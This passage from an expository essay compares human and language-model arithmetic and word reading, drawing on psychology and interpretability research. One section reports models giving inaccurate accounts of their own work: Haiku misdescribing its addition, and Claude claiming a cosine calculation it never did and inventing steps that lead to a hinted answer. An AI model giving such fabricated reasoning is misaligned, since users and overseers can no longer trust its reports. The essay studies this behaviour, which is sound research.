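The children's false reports were also short-lived. When every problem had a shortcut, 80% of the children reported it within five problems of first using it. There is no sign that Haiku's reports become accurate with use in this way, and that is a better candidate for a real difference from people than the false report itself. A model's weights normally stay fixed during a conversation, so using the circuit repeatedly wouldn't by itself strengthen a link to the words that describe it. Attention heads can copy information from earlier tokens,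 so in principle some trace of the calculation could be available when the model explains its answer. But on Lindsey and colleagues' account, training did not particularly encourage the model to use that trace.

### Working that a model writes first

Haiku explained its sum after it had answered. A chain of thought comes before the answer and is closer to a person thinking aloud, except that the model's later forward passes can use what it has written. If Claude writes "6 + 9 = 15, carry 1" before giving a total, the written 15 and 1 can help determine that total.

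Written steps can also be misleading, but in one Anthropic example they matched what researchers found inside the model. Claude had to find the square root of 0.64 as part of a problem, and the researchers' findings included features for the square root of 64. The root of 64 is 8, so the root of 0.64 is 0.8.

When the problem instead required the cosine of a large number, which Claude can't easily calculate, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of one. When given a hint about the final answer, it sometimes worked backwards and wrote steps that would lead there. For example, if a problem asks for five times a cosine and the user suggests that the answer is 4, a model working backwards could write that the cosine is 0.8, whatever its true value. Pupils do something similar when they copy an answer from the back of the book and then invent the working.

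People tend to report slow, stepwise work more accurately than fast recall, but this is only partly true of the models. Haiku's account of a one-pass sum was wrong and Claude's account of the square root was right, which fits the human pattern. The cosine is an exception, because Claude wrote out a slow calculation that it apparently never did. The accuracy of an account depends on whether the model needs the written step to reach its answer. A person multiplying 17 by 45 in steps needs the intermediate result, 315, before they can finish, so they are unlikely to have invented it afterwards. Researchers can test whether a model needs a step by changing what it has written and checking whether the answer changes too.

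These are a few examples from one company's models, and Anthropic acknowledges that its method captures only a fraction of what Claude computes, so the researchers could miss a calculation that Claude did perform. The examples show that written arithmetic can be faithful or unfaithful, but not how often each occurs.

### The baseline in people's own words

People's descriptions of how they calculate probably make human arithmetic look more like the school method than it is. The second-graders said they had added and subtracted when they had probably done neither. Adults who answer a general question may describe how people should add, and people who write explanations for learners have good reason to choose the standard procedure.

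This bias is stronger in some reports than in others. When LeFevre's participants said after each sum how they had solved it, they often mentioned shortcuts. People can also wrongly report that they remembered an answer when they calculated it quickly. The best available approach is to ask about one sum at a time, without suggesting a method, and to compare the replies with response times and errors. For example, people who say they round should find 36 + 59 easier than 36 + 57, because 59 is closer to 60. People who say they carry shouldn't find it easier, because 6 + 9 is, if anything, harder than 6 + 7.

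The same considerations apply to the forum readers who described their own arithmetic. The reader who recognised the "odd steps" was making a general claim, and Ericsson and Simon distrust reports of that kind. Another reader's account of multiplying 72 by 13 in steps is more believable, because a person would have to keep the two intermediate products in mind.

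## Reading words: people and language models

The argument about non-human computation can also be tested on reading. Many children learn to read English by sounding words out: they go through the letters of "cat" from left to right, say a sound for each and blend the sounds together. A language model can't do this as it reads, because it receives tokens instead of letters. That would be a large difference if adults read by sounding out. Whether they do is again a question about people, and psychologists have tested it for more than fifty years, mostly by asking people to read single words aloud.

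English spelling makes it doubtful that adults read only by applying rules for turning letters into sounds. A reader who applies the usual rules to "yacht" gets a word that rhymes with "matched". Adults say it correctly, so they must remember something about the word as a whole.

### Two routes from print to sound

In 1973 John Marshall and Freda Newcombe proposed that people can read a word aloud in two ways, and Kenneth Forster and Susan Chambers published a similar idea the same year. In what became the *dual-route model*, one route looks up the whole word in a mental dictionary, and the other converts letters to sounds by rule. The rules apply to *graphemes*, which are letters or groups of letters that stand for a single sound. "Thigh" has five letters but two graphemes, TH and IGH.

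Here is what each route does with two real words and an invented one:

| Print | Whole-word route | Letter-to-sound route | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | Finds "cat" and its pronunciation | C, A and T give "cat" | The routes agree, so the reader answers quickly |
| yacht | Finds "yacht", which rhymes with "hot" | Y, A, CH and T give a rhyme for "matched" | The routes conflict, so the reader is usually right but slower |
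| slint | Finds no entry | S, L, I, N and T give a rhyme for "mint" | The rules supply the answer, more slowly than for a known word |

The whole-word route still has some influence on "slint", because similar words such as "flint" and "slant" become slightly active. People read an invented word that resembles many real ones, such as "sare", faster than one that resembles few, such as "zuce".

Max Coltheart and four colleagues turned the theory into a computer program, which they described in *DRC* (2001). Both routes run at the same time and activate the same set of sounds. The program works in small steps called cycles. The dictionary route takes in all the letters at once and starts to activate sounds on cycle 4. The rule route starts on cycle 10 with the first letter and takes in another every 17 cycles, so it doesn't reach the T of "slint" until about cycle 78. The program includes something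 like the school method, but only as the slower of two routes. The full theory has three routes, according to the description of OpenDRC, an open-source version of the program. The third goes from the whole word to its sound through its meaning.

Jonathan Baron's 1977 comparison of the two reading routes to two hoses filling one bucket fits better than a race. If the first route to finish determined the answer, people would often mispronounce irregular words, but they usually pronounce them correctly and just take longer. Claude's two paths for 36 + 59 also run in parallel and combine their results. But Claude needs both paths to produce 95, while either reading route can pronounce "cat" alone.

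### Evidence from skilled readers

People take longer to read irregular words aloud than regular ones. The difference is typically some tens of milliseconds for rare words, and small or absent for very common ones such as "have". According to the dual-route model, this is because the dictionary route is faster for common words, so their pronunciation is nearly ready before the rules can interfere much.

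Irregular words also slow readers down more when the irregular part comes earlier. "Chef" slows people down more than "shoe", and "shoe" more than "crow", because the unusual grapheme comes first in "chef", second in "shoe" and third in "crow". This makes sense if readers apply letter-to-sound rules from left to right, since a wrong sound at the start of a word has longer to interfere. The pattern is good evidence that skilled readers do something like sounding out even when they know the word.

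Adults don't depend on converting known words letter by letter, though. Each extra letter makes an invented word slower to read, but length has little or no effect on known words. If adults had to convert "plant" letter by letter, they should take noticeably longer to read it than "cat".

In 1969 Gerald Reicher showed that a familiar word can help people identify its letters. He briefly flashed a word such as WORD, a scrambled string such as ORWD, or a single letter such as D. He then covered the display with a pattern and asked people which of two letters had appeared in a given position. For WORD the choice might be D or K, which both complete a word, so people couldn't work out the answer from the other three letters. They still did better with words than with scrambled strings or single letters, by roughly ten percentage points in typical versions of the experiment.

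The surrounding letters in a word help people identify each letter, which shouldn't happen if they had to identify every letter before they could recognise the word. James McClelland and David Rumelhart explained this result in 1981 with a computer model in which letters activate the words that contain them, and those words in turn strengthen their letters. Coltheart's team built a similar mechanism into their own program.

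The *DRC* article reports that many factors affect the program's times in the same way as people's. Pylyshyn wanted this sort of detailed match from a program that explains how people think. But the designers chose the strengths of the two routes so that the program would read both irregular and invented words correctly. The original version also couldn't read words of more than one syllable, and it explained disappointingly little of the variation in people's times from word to word.

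### Injuries that spare one route

Brain injuries can damage either route and largely spare the other. People with *surface dyslexia* can no longer rely on the dictionary route, so they read by rule and may say "iz-land" for "island". One patient, MP, read 93% of common irregular words but only 73% of rare ones. Another, KT, read 47% of the common ones and 26% of the rare ones. Both read regular and invented words almost normally.

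*Phonological dyslexia* is the reverse pattern. In 1983 Elaine Funnell described a patient who could read most real words but none of 20 invented ones. The two conditions form a double dissociation like the one Dehaene and Cohen found in arithmetic.

People with *deep dyslexia* make mistakes of meaning when they read. Marshall and Newcombe described a patient in 1966 who read CANARY as "parrot" and COLLEGE as "school". People with this condition also have great difficulty reading invented words. Researchers disagree about its cause, but losing the letter-to-sound rules can't explain it alone, because an intact dictionary route would still produce "canary".

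The school picture of reading best fits people with *pure alexia*, which usually follows damage towards the back of the left side of the brain. Patients can still write and understand speech, but they can't recognise a written word at a glance, even one they have just written. Many cope by reading one letter at a time, and each additional letter may add half a second to several seconds. A healthy adult reads short and long familiar words in about the same time, and an adult who reads every word letter by letter has usually lost the ability to do this. The match with school isn't exact, because many patients name the letters ("see, ay, tee") instead of sounding them out.

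### One network instead of a dictionary and rules

In 1989 Mark Seidenberg and James McClelland proposed a different account, in which the reader needs no list of words or rules. They trained a small artificial neural network to turn spellings into pronunciations by adjusting its connections whenever it made an error. The same connections produced both the regular pronunciation of "mint" and the irregular pronunciation of "pint".

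The network was poor at invented words, though, and read only 68% of one set of 52 correctly. Coltheart and his colleagues then extracted letter-to-sound rules from the same training words, and these rules gave the right answer for nearly 98%. The training words therefore contained enough information, so the fault lay in the network.

In 1996 David Plaut, McClelland, Seidenberg and Karalyn Patterson improved the network by giving it graphemes as input. It learned all 2,972 training words and read invented ones almost as well as people did. It still mispronounced "jinje", rhyming it with "wine", because none of its training words ended in "-inje".

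Both camps describe two routes from spelling to sound, but they disagree about how each one works. Seidenberg and McClelland called their own model a dual-route one, and its full design includes a path through meaning as well as a direct path. In Coltheart's program, the rule route gets every irregular word wrong, so the reader needs a dictionary entry for each one. In the network account, the direct path learns many irregular words, and the path through meaning helps with some of the rest.

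Researchers can test this difference in patients. If the network account is right, people who lose the meanings of words should start to misread irregular words, particularly rare ones. Plaut and his colleagues reproduced the reading of patients MP and KT by training a network with support from meaning and then removing that support. Training the network longer before removing it produced KT's more severe problem. But some patients with severe loss of meaning still read irregular words normally. Plaut's team suggested that these people had never relied much on meaning to read aloud, which is possible but hard to check once the meanings are lost.

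Results from healthy readers give the network account some support. In 1979 Robert Glushko found that people are slower to read regular words such as "wave" if a similar word, such as "have", breaks the pattern. A strict rule would apply equally well to "wave" and "wade", but a network that learns from all these words at once should do worse on "wave".

In both theories, people don't normally use the school method to read a familiar word. The network account is further from that method because it replaces the rules with learned patterns. It is also more like a language model, which learns by adjusting connections too. If Seidenberg and McClelland are right, people also read without an explicit dictionary and rules, so lacking them can't be what makes a language model's reading non-human.

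### The letters readers miss

Skilled readers can overlook letters in words they know well. For example, the sentence "Half of the profits of the fair went to fix the roof of the hall" contains eight "f"s. The three in "of" are the easiest to miss, perhaps partly because they sound like "v".

In 1976 Alice Healy asked students to mark every "t" as they read a passage. They missed a disproportionate number in the word "the", and more in common nouns than in rare ones. Healy concluded that people read very familiar words as units and may move on before they finish identifying the letters. Asher Koriat and Seth Greenberg later argued that a word's grammatical role matters too. In their account, readers use words such as "the" to work out the structure of a sentence and then turn their attention to its meaning.

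Familiar words made letters harder to notice in Healy's experiment and easier to identify in Reicher's because the tasks differed. Reicher's participants had to report a letter they had barely seen, and recognising the word helped them recover it. Healy's participants could look at the letters for as long as they liked, but they were reading on through a text. Recognising a whole word can therefore help or hinder people in identifying its letters, which matters when comparing their mistakes with those of language models.

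### From tokens to words

Before a language model processes text, a separate program called a tokenizer divides it into tokens. The tokenizer usually keeps common words whole but splits rarer ones into pieces that may have little to do with their meaning or sound. *From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "unhappiness", which a tokenizer may split into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model receives a number identifying each piece, with no direct record of the letters.

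Models seem to assemble these pieces into words, which researchers call *detokenization*. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) traces the term to a 2022 study of neurons that responded to "Libertarian", which the model had received as "Libert" and "arian". Kaplan and colleagues gave 10,000 real words and 10,000 invented ones to Llama 2 7B, an older Meta model with 32 layers. They made the invented words by shuffling pieces of the real ones. A simple classifier could tell the two groups apart with 89% accuracy from the model's activity at the last piece. At the second-to-last piece of longer words, its accuracy was only 61%, so the difference mostly appears once the word is complete. Psychologists often ask people to tell real words from invented ones too, a task they call lexical decision.

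Other tests by Kaplan and colleagues are more convincing because the model had to use the assembled word. They copied its activity at the last piece of a word into a new prompt that asked the model to repeat the word. With activity from layers 5 to 7, the model reproduced the whole word, piece by piece, up to 64% of the time. It failed on 22.6% of the words whichever layer the activity came from, so its inner dictionary may have gaps.

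Spelling mistakes disrupt the process without stopping it. When the researchers swapped, removed or added a letter, the activity at the last piece most closely matched the correctly spelled word in about 40% of cases at the best layer, compared with more than 80% for correctly spelled words that they had split artificially. People can also read misspelled words, but Keith Rayner and three colleagues found in 2006 that they read sentences about 11% more slowly when the words had neighbouring letters swapped in the middle.

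Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, identified more of the steps. They split words that normally form one token, so that "poor" became "po" and "or", and "error" became "err" and "or". In Llama 2, attention heads in the second layer carry information about the first piece to the last one, and the MLP in the same layer then combines it with the last piece. When the researchers replaced the attention output for "error" with the one for "poor", the model's later activity resembled its activity for "poor", although its input was still "err" and "or".

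The same two stages appeared in all twelve models they tested. Longer words needed more layers, but not in proportion to their length. Llama 2 had mostly assembled two-piece words by layer 2 and six-piece words by layer 6. This faintly resembles the small effect of length on how people read words they know, though layers don't measure time and pieces aren't letters.

A model can also misread a word because of how the word is split. Llama 2 assembled "advanced" correctly from "ad" and "vanced", but not from "advance" and "d". In the second case it predicted continuations such as "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" had started a new word. A person reading "advanced" on a page wouldn't make that mistake.

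The argument about dictionaries and networks has a counterpart in language models. Kaplan and colleagues describe the MLPs as retrieving whole words from an inner lexicon. When Busigin and Pinter gradually increased the MLP's output to its normal strength, the assembled word became gradually more accurate, without the sudden step that would suggest a lookup. Their result is closer to Seidenberg and McClelland's graded network than to Coltheart's dictionary. But they tested only words that the tokenizer could have kept whole. Models might need a different process for rare words and names that always arrive in pieces.

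### Two ways to copy a word

In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) borrow the name of the theory of human reading for a finding about how models copy text. They compare this copying to that of a person transferring text from a leaflet into a notebook, who has to copy a string of random letters character by character but can remember a meaningful phrase a few words at a time.

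Language models contain *induction heads*, attention heads that help them repeat earlier text. If "waxwing" appeared before as "w", "ax" and "wing", and the model has just produced "w" again, a token induction head finds the earlier "w" and makes the token that followed it, "ax", more likely. Feucht and colleagues found other heads, which they call *concept induction heads*, that attend further ahead to the end of the earlier word, where the model stores the meaning of the whole word.

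To test whether the two kinds do different jobs, the researchers replaced the output of selected heads in Llama 2 7B with its average value, which removed any information about the particular text:

| Task | Without token heads | Without concept heads |
|---|---|---|
| Copying random tokens | Fails | Mostly unaffected |
| Translating words, finding synonyms or opposites | Mostly unaffected | Gets much worse |
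| Copying English words | Mostly unaffected | Mostly unaffected |

The model can still copy English words after either kind of damage because it can use either route, just as a person can when reading "cat". When Llama 2 lost 32 of its token heads and had to copy a sentence from a novel, it kept most of the meaning but left out "not without pleasure" and changed "in many cases" to "many times". Llama 3 8B also kept most of the meaning when it copied a short piece of computer code, but it rewrote the loop in a more compact form.

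The concept heads also seem to carry meaning independently of language. The researchers recorded these heads' activity while the model translated the Spanish word for "child" into Italian. When they copied that activity into the model as it translated a different word from Japanese into Chinese, the model tended to produce the Chinese word for "child".

Feucht and colleagues compare a model without token heads to a patient with deep dyslexia. The model's paraphrases resemble such a patient's reading "canary" as "parrot", and damage destroys and spares similar abilities in both. The similarity is less clear in some models. In Pythia, removing token heads also impaired translation and synonyms, perhaps because the model had trained on much less text and its two routes hadn't fully separated.

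The analogy doesn't extend much further. The human theory's letter route converts spelling to sound, so it can go wrong on "yacht", whereas the model's token route only copies its input, and "yacht" is no harder to copy than "cat". The main evidence for the human theory, slow responses to irregular words, therefore has no counterpart in this experiment. The concept heads are also more like the human route through meaning than like the one that looks up a pronunciation. Removing a model's token heads doesn't reproduce the injury in deep dyslexia either, since that probably involves more than losing the letter-to-sound route.

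People who copy text would be a better human comparison. If copyists who hurry or can't look back keep the meaning but change small words, their errors would be closer to what the damaged model did than any error in reading aloud.

### Counting the r's in "strawberry"

Language models became notorious for writing that "strawberry" contains two r's. Part of the problem, and the usual explanation, is that they receive tokens rather than individual letters. The evidence suggests that counting also causes trouble.

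*Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (2024) reports that models could recognise which letters a word contained but often miscounted them, especially letters that appeared more than once. *CharBench* (2025) found that performance depended more on how many times the letter occurred than on how the tokenizer had divided the word. *LLM The Genius Paradox* (2024) rejects the tokenizer explanation because altering words to expose more of their letters didn't help every model tested. Models also miscount repeated tokens, a task that doesn't require spelling. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) attributes this to a failure to pass information to the right place inside the model.

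In *SyntaxBench*, Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026) found a larger role for tokens when they asked eight models to count the characters in a word. Without written reasoning, accuracy fell from 97.7% for words of one token to 46.2% for words of six or more. Words with more tokens also tend to be longer, so the drop alone doesn't prove that tokens caused it. But the researchers also tested random strings of the same lengths, which tokenizers break into smaller pieces. Across all the tasks, they found a statistically clear difference between words and random strings in 25 of 197 comparisons, and the random strings were easier in 23 of them.

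In Reicher's experiment, people found letters easier to identify in words than in scrambled strings, which is the opposite of the pattern suggested by a language model's miscounting of letters. Healy's experiment is a closer match, since people had to search for letters and found them harder to spot in familiar words. It is unclear whether this missed-letter effect is a real parallel to the model's miscounting.

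Both people and language models may have information that doesn't reach their answers. A reader who misses the "t" in "the" can still spell the word. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) found something similar in small models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. When the models had to choose in a single forward pass whether a letter occurred one, two or three times, they did little better than chance. Yet simple classifiers could recover information about the count from the early and middle layers. Some components in the last layers lowered the score of the right answer. This effect is stronger evidence than the classifiers' success.

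However, people and models make different patterns of errors. Healy's readers missed more letters in common words, while the 2024 study of letter counting found that word frequency had no significant effect on models' errors. Some of the models that Datta and colleagues tested answered "one" nearly every time, and others spread their answers almost evenly. Neither pattern looks like the errors of a reader who moves on too soon. People and models may both have trouble with letters because they handle larger units, but models don't seem to show the missed-letter effect.

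A tester could compare people with language models more fairly by saying "strawberry" aloud and asking for an immediate count of the r's, instead of showing the printed word. The person would then have to remember the spelling and count without listing the letters.

A model with room to write can list the letters in a word. *Decoder-Hybrid-Decoder Architecture for Efficient Reasoning with Long Generation* (2025) shows a model counting the r's in the misspelling "strawberrry". It writes out all eleven letters, finds an "r" at positions 3, 8, 9 and 10, and correctly answers four. It then goes back over the question several times, and at one point spells "strawberry" correctly but says the word has two r's. The model works letter by letter here, much as people do in the school account of reading.

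Written reasoning usually helps with such tasks, but not always. In the tests by Larni and colleagues, accuracy on the longest words was 46.2% without it and 75% with it, though the two figures come from different sets of models. Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy at recognising palindromes fell from 95.2% to 88.6% when it used written reasoning.

Newer models usually get "strawberry" right, but this may not mean that they can count letters in general. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) shows leading chatbots from November 2025 answering the original question correctly but failing on slight variations, such as a misspelling with an extra "r". It also presents signs that developers had trained models on this question. When a TechRadar reporter later tested GPT-5.5, it found all three r's in "strawberry" but only two of the three in "cranberry". These are selected examples, so they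 show that the mistake still occurs but not how often. Among the openly available models that Larni and colleagues tested, larger ones did much better at counting characters. After seeing four examples, Qwen3.5 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters scored 69.8%, 88.0% and 95.8%.

### Speech, eyes and a fixed vocabulary

People learn to speak before they read, so a child who sounds out "cat" arrives at a word they already know. Sound still matters to adults, who read the invented word "brane" aloud faster than "brene" because "brane" sounds like "brain". A model trained only on text can learn that two spellings rhyme, both from patterns in spelling and from what people write about rhymes, but it has never heard either word, so it has no equivalent of the route from letters to familiar speech. This is a clearer difference from people than the failure to use the school method, because skilled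 readers still use the letter-to-sound route.

People also have to move their eyes, typically looking at one place for about a quarter of a second and then jumping seven to nine letters ahead. They skip many short words, and about one jump in ten goes backwards. A model runs every token through the same layers, so "the" gets as many steps of processing as "yacht". It doesn't need to go back as readers do, because its attention heads can draw on any earlier token. A reader takes in the beginning and end of a short word together, but a model of the usual design can't put together a word that is split into several tokens until it reaches the last one, because activity at one token can't depend on later tokens.

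Lastly, a model's tokens are fixed before its training begins. The tokenizer's designers choose them by counting how often pieces of text occur, so common words are whole and rare ones are in pieces, which can resemble the result of reading experience. A child who sees "yacht" often enough comes to recognise it at a glance, whereas a model receives a rare word in the same pieces however often it sees it, though training can teach it to assemble them better. Kaplan and colleagues relaxed this limit without any further training by adding assembled words to a model's vocabulary as single tokens. The model could both read and write them with little or no loss of accuracy.

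## The same number tasks given to people and models

Hardly any researchers have given people and language models the same sums under the same conditions, though this is the obvious way to find out whether they calculate alike. Most test models alone and compare the results with earlier experiments on people, or with what they suppose people do. They also have to rely on errors, because they can't learn anything about a forward pass from response times. Models make few errors on sums as short as 36 + 59, so researchers test them on much longer sums than psychologists give people.

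| Signature | School method predicts | People show | Models show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem size | Nothing for single digits, which it takes as known | Slower on larger single-digit sums | Untested on single digits; less accurate on longer numbers |
| Distance (close numbers are harder to compare) | No effect, since only the first differing column matters | Slower when the numbers are close | Present in some models and tasks, absent in others |
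| Carrying | More time and errors with each carry | Almost two seconds slower, and worse when the ones add up to more | No trend with the number of carries in GPT-3.5; in newer models, many errors where a column adds up to 9 or 10 |
| Near-miss errors | One column wrong, so the answer is off by a multiple of 1, 10 or 100 | Column errors on paper; untested on the models' sums | Often one wrong digit |
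| Use of estimation | None | A sense of size separate from exact calculation | A rough path inside Haiku, but mostly exact answers when asked to estimate |
| Grouping of digits (8302080 or 8,302,080) | No effect | Untested on the models' sums | Large effect in GPT-3.5, still visible in GPT-5 |

### Size and practice

People take longer to add 8 and 9 than 2 and 3, which is called the problem-size effect. Models rarely get either sum wrong, so their errors can't show whether they have the same effect. Size does affect their accuracy on harder calculations. In *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026) report that GPT-4, now an old model, got 99% of single-digit multiplications right, 43% of three-digit ones and 5% of five-digit ones. They didn't give people the same test, but few adults could multiply two five-digit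 numbers in their heads, so this decline doesn't distinguish models from people.

The effect of practice is a closer parallel. One explanation for the human problem-size effect is that textbooks give children less practice with larger sums. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2025) cites a 2022 study by Yasaman Razeghi and colleagues in which GPT-J was more accurate with numbers that appeared more often in its training text. But memorising common sums doesn't fully explain models' accuracy, because Llama 3 8B gets about half of all sums of seven two-digit numbers right, and there are around 100 trillion of those.

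### A compressed number line

People seem to sense quantity on a compressed scale, so 10 and 20 feel further apart than 110 and 120. Psychologists often describe this scale as logarithmic, meaning the step from 10 to 100 is as long as the step from 100 to 1,000.

AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Number Representations in LLMs*, looked for such a scale in six models. They recorded each model's activity as it was about to repeat a number, then used two statistical methods to turn that activity into a position on a line. The gap between 1,000 and 10,000 would be ten times the gap between 100 and 1,000 on an evenly spaced line, but equal to it on a logarithmic one. With one method, each gap was between 0.54 and 1.33 times the one before, which is close to logarithmic. With the other, this ratio ranged from 1.15 to almost 15, so the result depends heavily on the method.

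Longer numbers also take up more tokens in some models, and this alone might put the numbers in order. To check this, the researchers replaced the numbers with random letter strings of similar lengths. Two of the six models ordered the strings almost as well as the numbers.

*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) offers stronger evidence for compression. In versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, a logarithmic scale described the differences between numbers from 1 to 1,000 better than an evenly spaced one in all 16 later layers. Logarithmic size explained 55% to 63% of the pattern, while the number of digits explained only 8% to 15%. Cacioli also counted six million whole numbers in web pages and found that small numbers are far more common than large ones. A system with limited precision does best to use most of it for common values, which produces a roughly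 logarithmic scale. People and models may therefore have similar scales because they are exposed to similar numbers, even if they calculate in different ways.

### Telling close numbers apart

If a person's number line is compressed, 98 and 99 should be harder to tell apart than 8 and 9, because the relative difference between them is much smaller. People are also slower to compare numbers that are close together. In *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models*, Shaki, Kraus and Wooldridge (2023) converted laboratory experiments into text and reported this distance effect in GPT-3. They speculated about whether the model had imitated the human effects or reinvented them.

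Cacioli's more recent tests gave mixed results. Some questions worded the quantities differently, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight", so that a model couldn't just compare digits. Llama could reliably tell two quantities apart if they differed by about 20%, which Cacioli describes as within the human range. Mistral showed no such threshold. Both models did no better than guessing at comparing durations or distances, although their internal scales for these were also logarithmic. A logarithmic scale inside a model is therefore weak evidence that the model uses it. Altering the models' internal activity affected their comparisons mainly in the early layers, where the logarithmic pattern was weakest.

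Cacioli didn't test people on these questions. An adult with a moment to think would work out that three dozen is 36 and get the answer right every time. The human range presumably comes from tasks in which people can't calculate, such as comparing clouds of dots at a glance.

Levy and Geva found no distance effect when Llama 3 8B compared numbers written in digits. They used pairs that differed in a single digit, such as 121 and 171. If closeness in value made comparison harder, the model should have done worst when only the ones digit differed. It was right 94% of the time on those pairs, 97% when the tens differed and 92% when the hundreds differed. This result is compatible with the 20% threshold that Cacioli found in a version of the same model, because a model can compare two numbers in digits digit by digit, but "three dozen" has no digits to compare. People can compare digits too,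 but their response times show the distance effect even with single digits.

Models also mix digits and value when asked how similar two numbers are. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (2025), Marjieh and colleagues asked several models to compare every pair of whole numbers from 0 to 999. The answers reflected both closeness in value on a compressed scale and the number of digits that must change to turn one number into the other. These two measures can give very different results. For example, 398 is only 3 away from 401 and 100 away from 498, but turning it into 401 means changing all three digits, while turning it into 498 means changing just one.

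People show something like this mixture too. When they compare 47 and 62, the ones digits influence them, even though those digits have no bearing on the answer. The researchers compared the models' answers with mathematical measures of distance rather than with people's answers, though it would be easy enough to ask people the same question.

### One wrong digit

Models' wrong answers in addition tend to be close to the right answer in digits but not in value. Levy and Geva give the example of 132 + 238 + 324 + 139 = 833, for which a model is more likely to answer 823 or 633 than 831 or 834. They gave 5,000 sums of seven numbers to Llama 3 8B, and most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. On sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the errors were in a single digit, often not the last one. GPT-4o made similar errors on sums of twenty numbers.

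Levy and Geva explain this by how the model stores numbers. They found a separate circular code for each decimal digit, and a simple program could use these codes to recover every digit of a number 91% of the time. A similar program for reading the whole value directly was right less than 1% of the time. If each digit has its own code, a disturbance can change one digit without affecting the others, whereas a system that stored only the total size would be more likely to give an answer slightly too large or too small.

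Someone using column addition, the method taught in school, would make the same kind of mistake. In the example, the ones digits add to 23, so a pupil who carries 1 instead of 2 gets 823. A pupil who misreads 324 as 124 gets 633. These errors count against the idea that Llama adds by estimating, but they can't distinguish its method from column addition, even though researchers have found no chain of carries running from right to left inside such models. To compare these errors with people's, researchers would need to give people the same long sums, without paper, and record the wrong answers.

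### Carries in older models

People take almost two seconds longer when a sum requires carrying, so several researchers have looked for a carry effect in models. In *Do Language Models Exhibit the Same Cognitive Biases in Problem Solving* (2024), Opedal and colleagues divided solving word problems into understanding the text, planning the solution and calculating the answer. They wrote new problems to test models for the typical biases that earlier research had found in children at each step. The models showed biases like children's in understanding and planning, but not in calculating, the step where children have trouble with carries.

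In the same year Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, traced the errors of GPT-3.5 to the way it received the digits. Its tokenizer cut long numbers into groups of three, starting from the left. Here is one of their sums with the token boundaries marked:

```
  830|208|0
+ 352|945|6
-----------
 118|315|36
```

The first groups, 830 and 352, add up to 1,182, and a carry from the next groups makes it 1,183. But the answer's first token has room only for 118, so the 3 has to go into the next token, with digits that come from a different part of the sum.

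GPT-3.5 got only 8.25% of sums right when the answer was longer than both of the numbers added. When it erred, it always got the first three digits right and the fourth wrong, though the wrong digit followed little pattern. Writing the numbers with commas, as in 8,302,080, makes the groups of digits start from the right, so each group in the answer lines up with the groups being added. Over a mixed set of sums, this raised accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8%. Other separators, such as "#", worked about as well, but adding tokens without regrouping the digits didn't help. GPT-3.5 could also do the regrouping itself if shown examples that first repeated the sum with commas.

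People see digits, so they have no reason to make this kind of error in the fourth digit of a long answer. A person adding long numbers might well find commas useful, but for a different reason, which is that commas make it easier to keep their place.

Singh and Strouse also found that GPT-3.5's accuracy didn't fall as the number of carries rose, once they set aside the sums with longer answers. But nearly all the remaining errors were off by one in the last digit of a token. That digit depends on a carry from the next token, which the model hasn't written yet. Carries within a token seem to have caused little trouble, and counting them together with carries between tokens would hide the difference.

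### Long sums in newer models

Models newer than GPT-3.5 still make errors that depend on tokens and carries. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) gave several models 100 sums of each length from 1 to 100 digits and told them to write only the answer. The models included Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from 2025. Accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers got longer, and most models made some mistakes at 20 digits. A version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code did much better, since it usually used a short program to do the sum. Its remaining errors came from not using a program or from miscopying the result.

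Two kinds of mistake accounted for 87.9% of Claude's errors, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 92.4% of Gemini's. One is misalignment, in which the model adds the numbers as if one of them were shifted sideways. The sum 555,555 + 123,456 should give 679,011, but if the first number is shifted one place to the left, the answer begins 5679. Misalignment was the main problem for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It also reflects how the tokenizer splits digits. GPT-5, which receives digits in groups of three, was more accurate on numbers whose length was a multiple of three, since these left no shorter group at the end. When Claude misaligned numbers, the shift was most often three places, while for Gemini, which appears to receive single digits, it was usually one.

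Pupils also misalign columns on paper, but they can see whether the columns line up, whereas a language model receives both numbers in one long row.

Claude's most common mistake was what Bie and colleagues call a close carry error, in which the model carries when a column adds up to 9 or fails to carry when it adds up to 10. These errors seem largely random. If they are independent, a model that gets each borderline carry wrong with probability *p* will get all *n* of them right with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 1%, a 75-digit sum with 15 borderline carries comes out right 86% of the time. This formula fitted some models well, though several were less likely to go wrong at the last borderline column.

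The researchers say that AI systems fail to keep pace with kindergartners at simple arithmetic. But they tested no kindergartners, who would struggle to add two 40-digit numbers. An adult would need paper and would write the answer from right to left, whereas the models had to write it from left to right without intermediate steps. It's hard to think of a human task that corresponds to this under the matching rule, since it is neither quick mental arithmetic nor written work.

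### Borderline carries

To explain errors at the borderline, Wen and colleagues suggest in *The Shape of Addition* (2026) that a model represents the carry into a column as a continuous quantity, the *carry potential*, and then rounds it down to a whole number. The carry potential is the total of the column to the right divided by 10, plus the total of the next column divided by 100, and so on.

In 147 + 255, the tens digits add up to 9 and the ones digits to 12. The carry potential for the hundreds column is therefore 0.9 + 0.12 = 1.02, which rounds down to a carry of 1. A little noise inside the model could push 1.02 below 1, and the carry would disappear. In 36 + 59, the carry potential for the tens column is 1.5, as far as possible from a whole number. Off-by-one errors did cluster where the carry potential was near a whole number, and were rare where it was about halfway between two.

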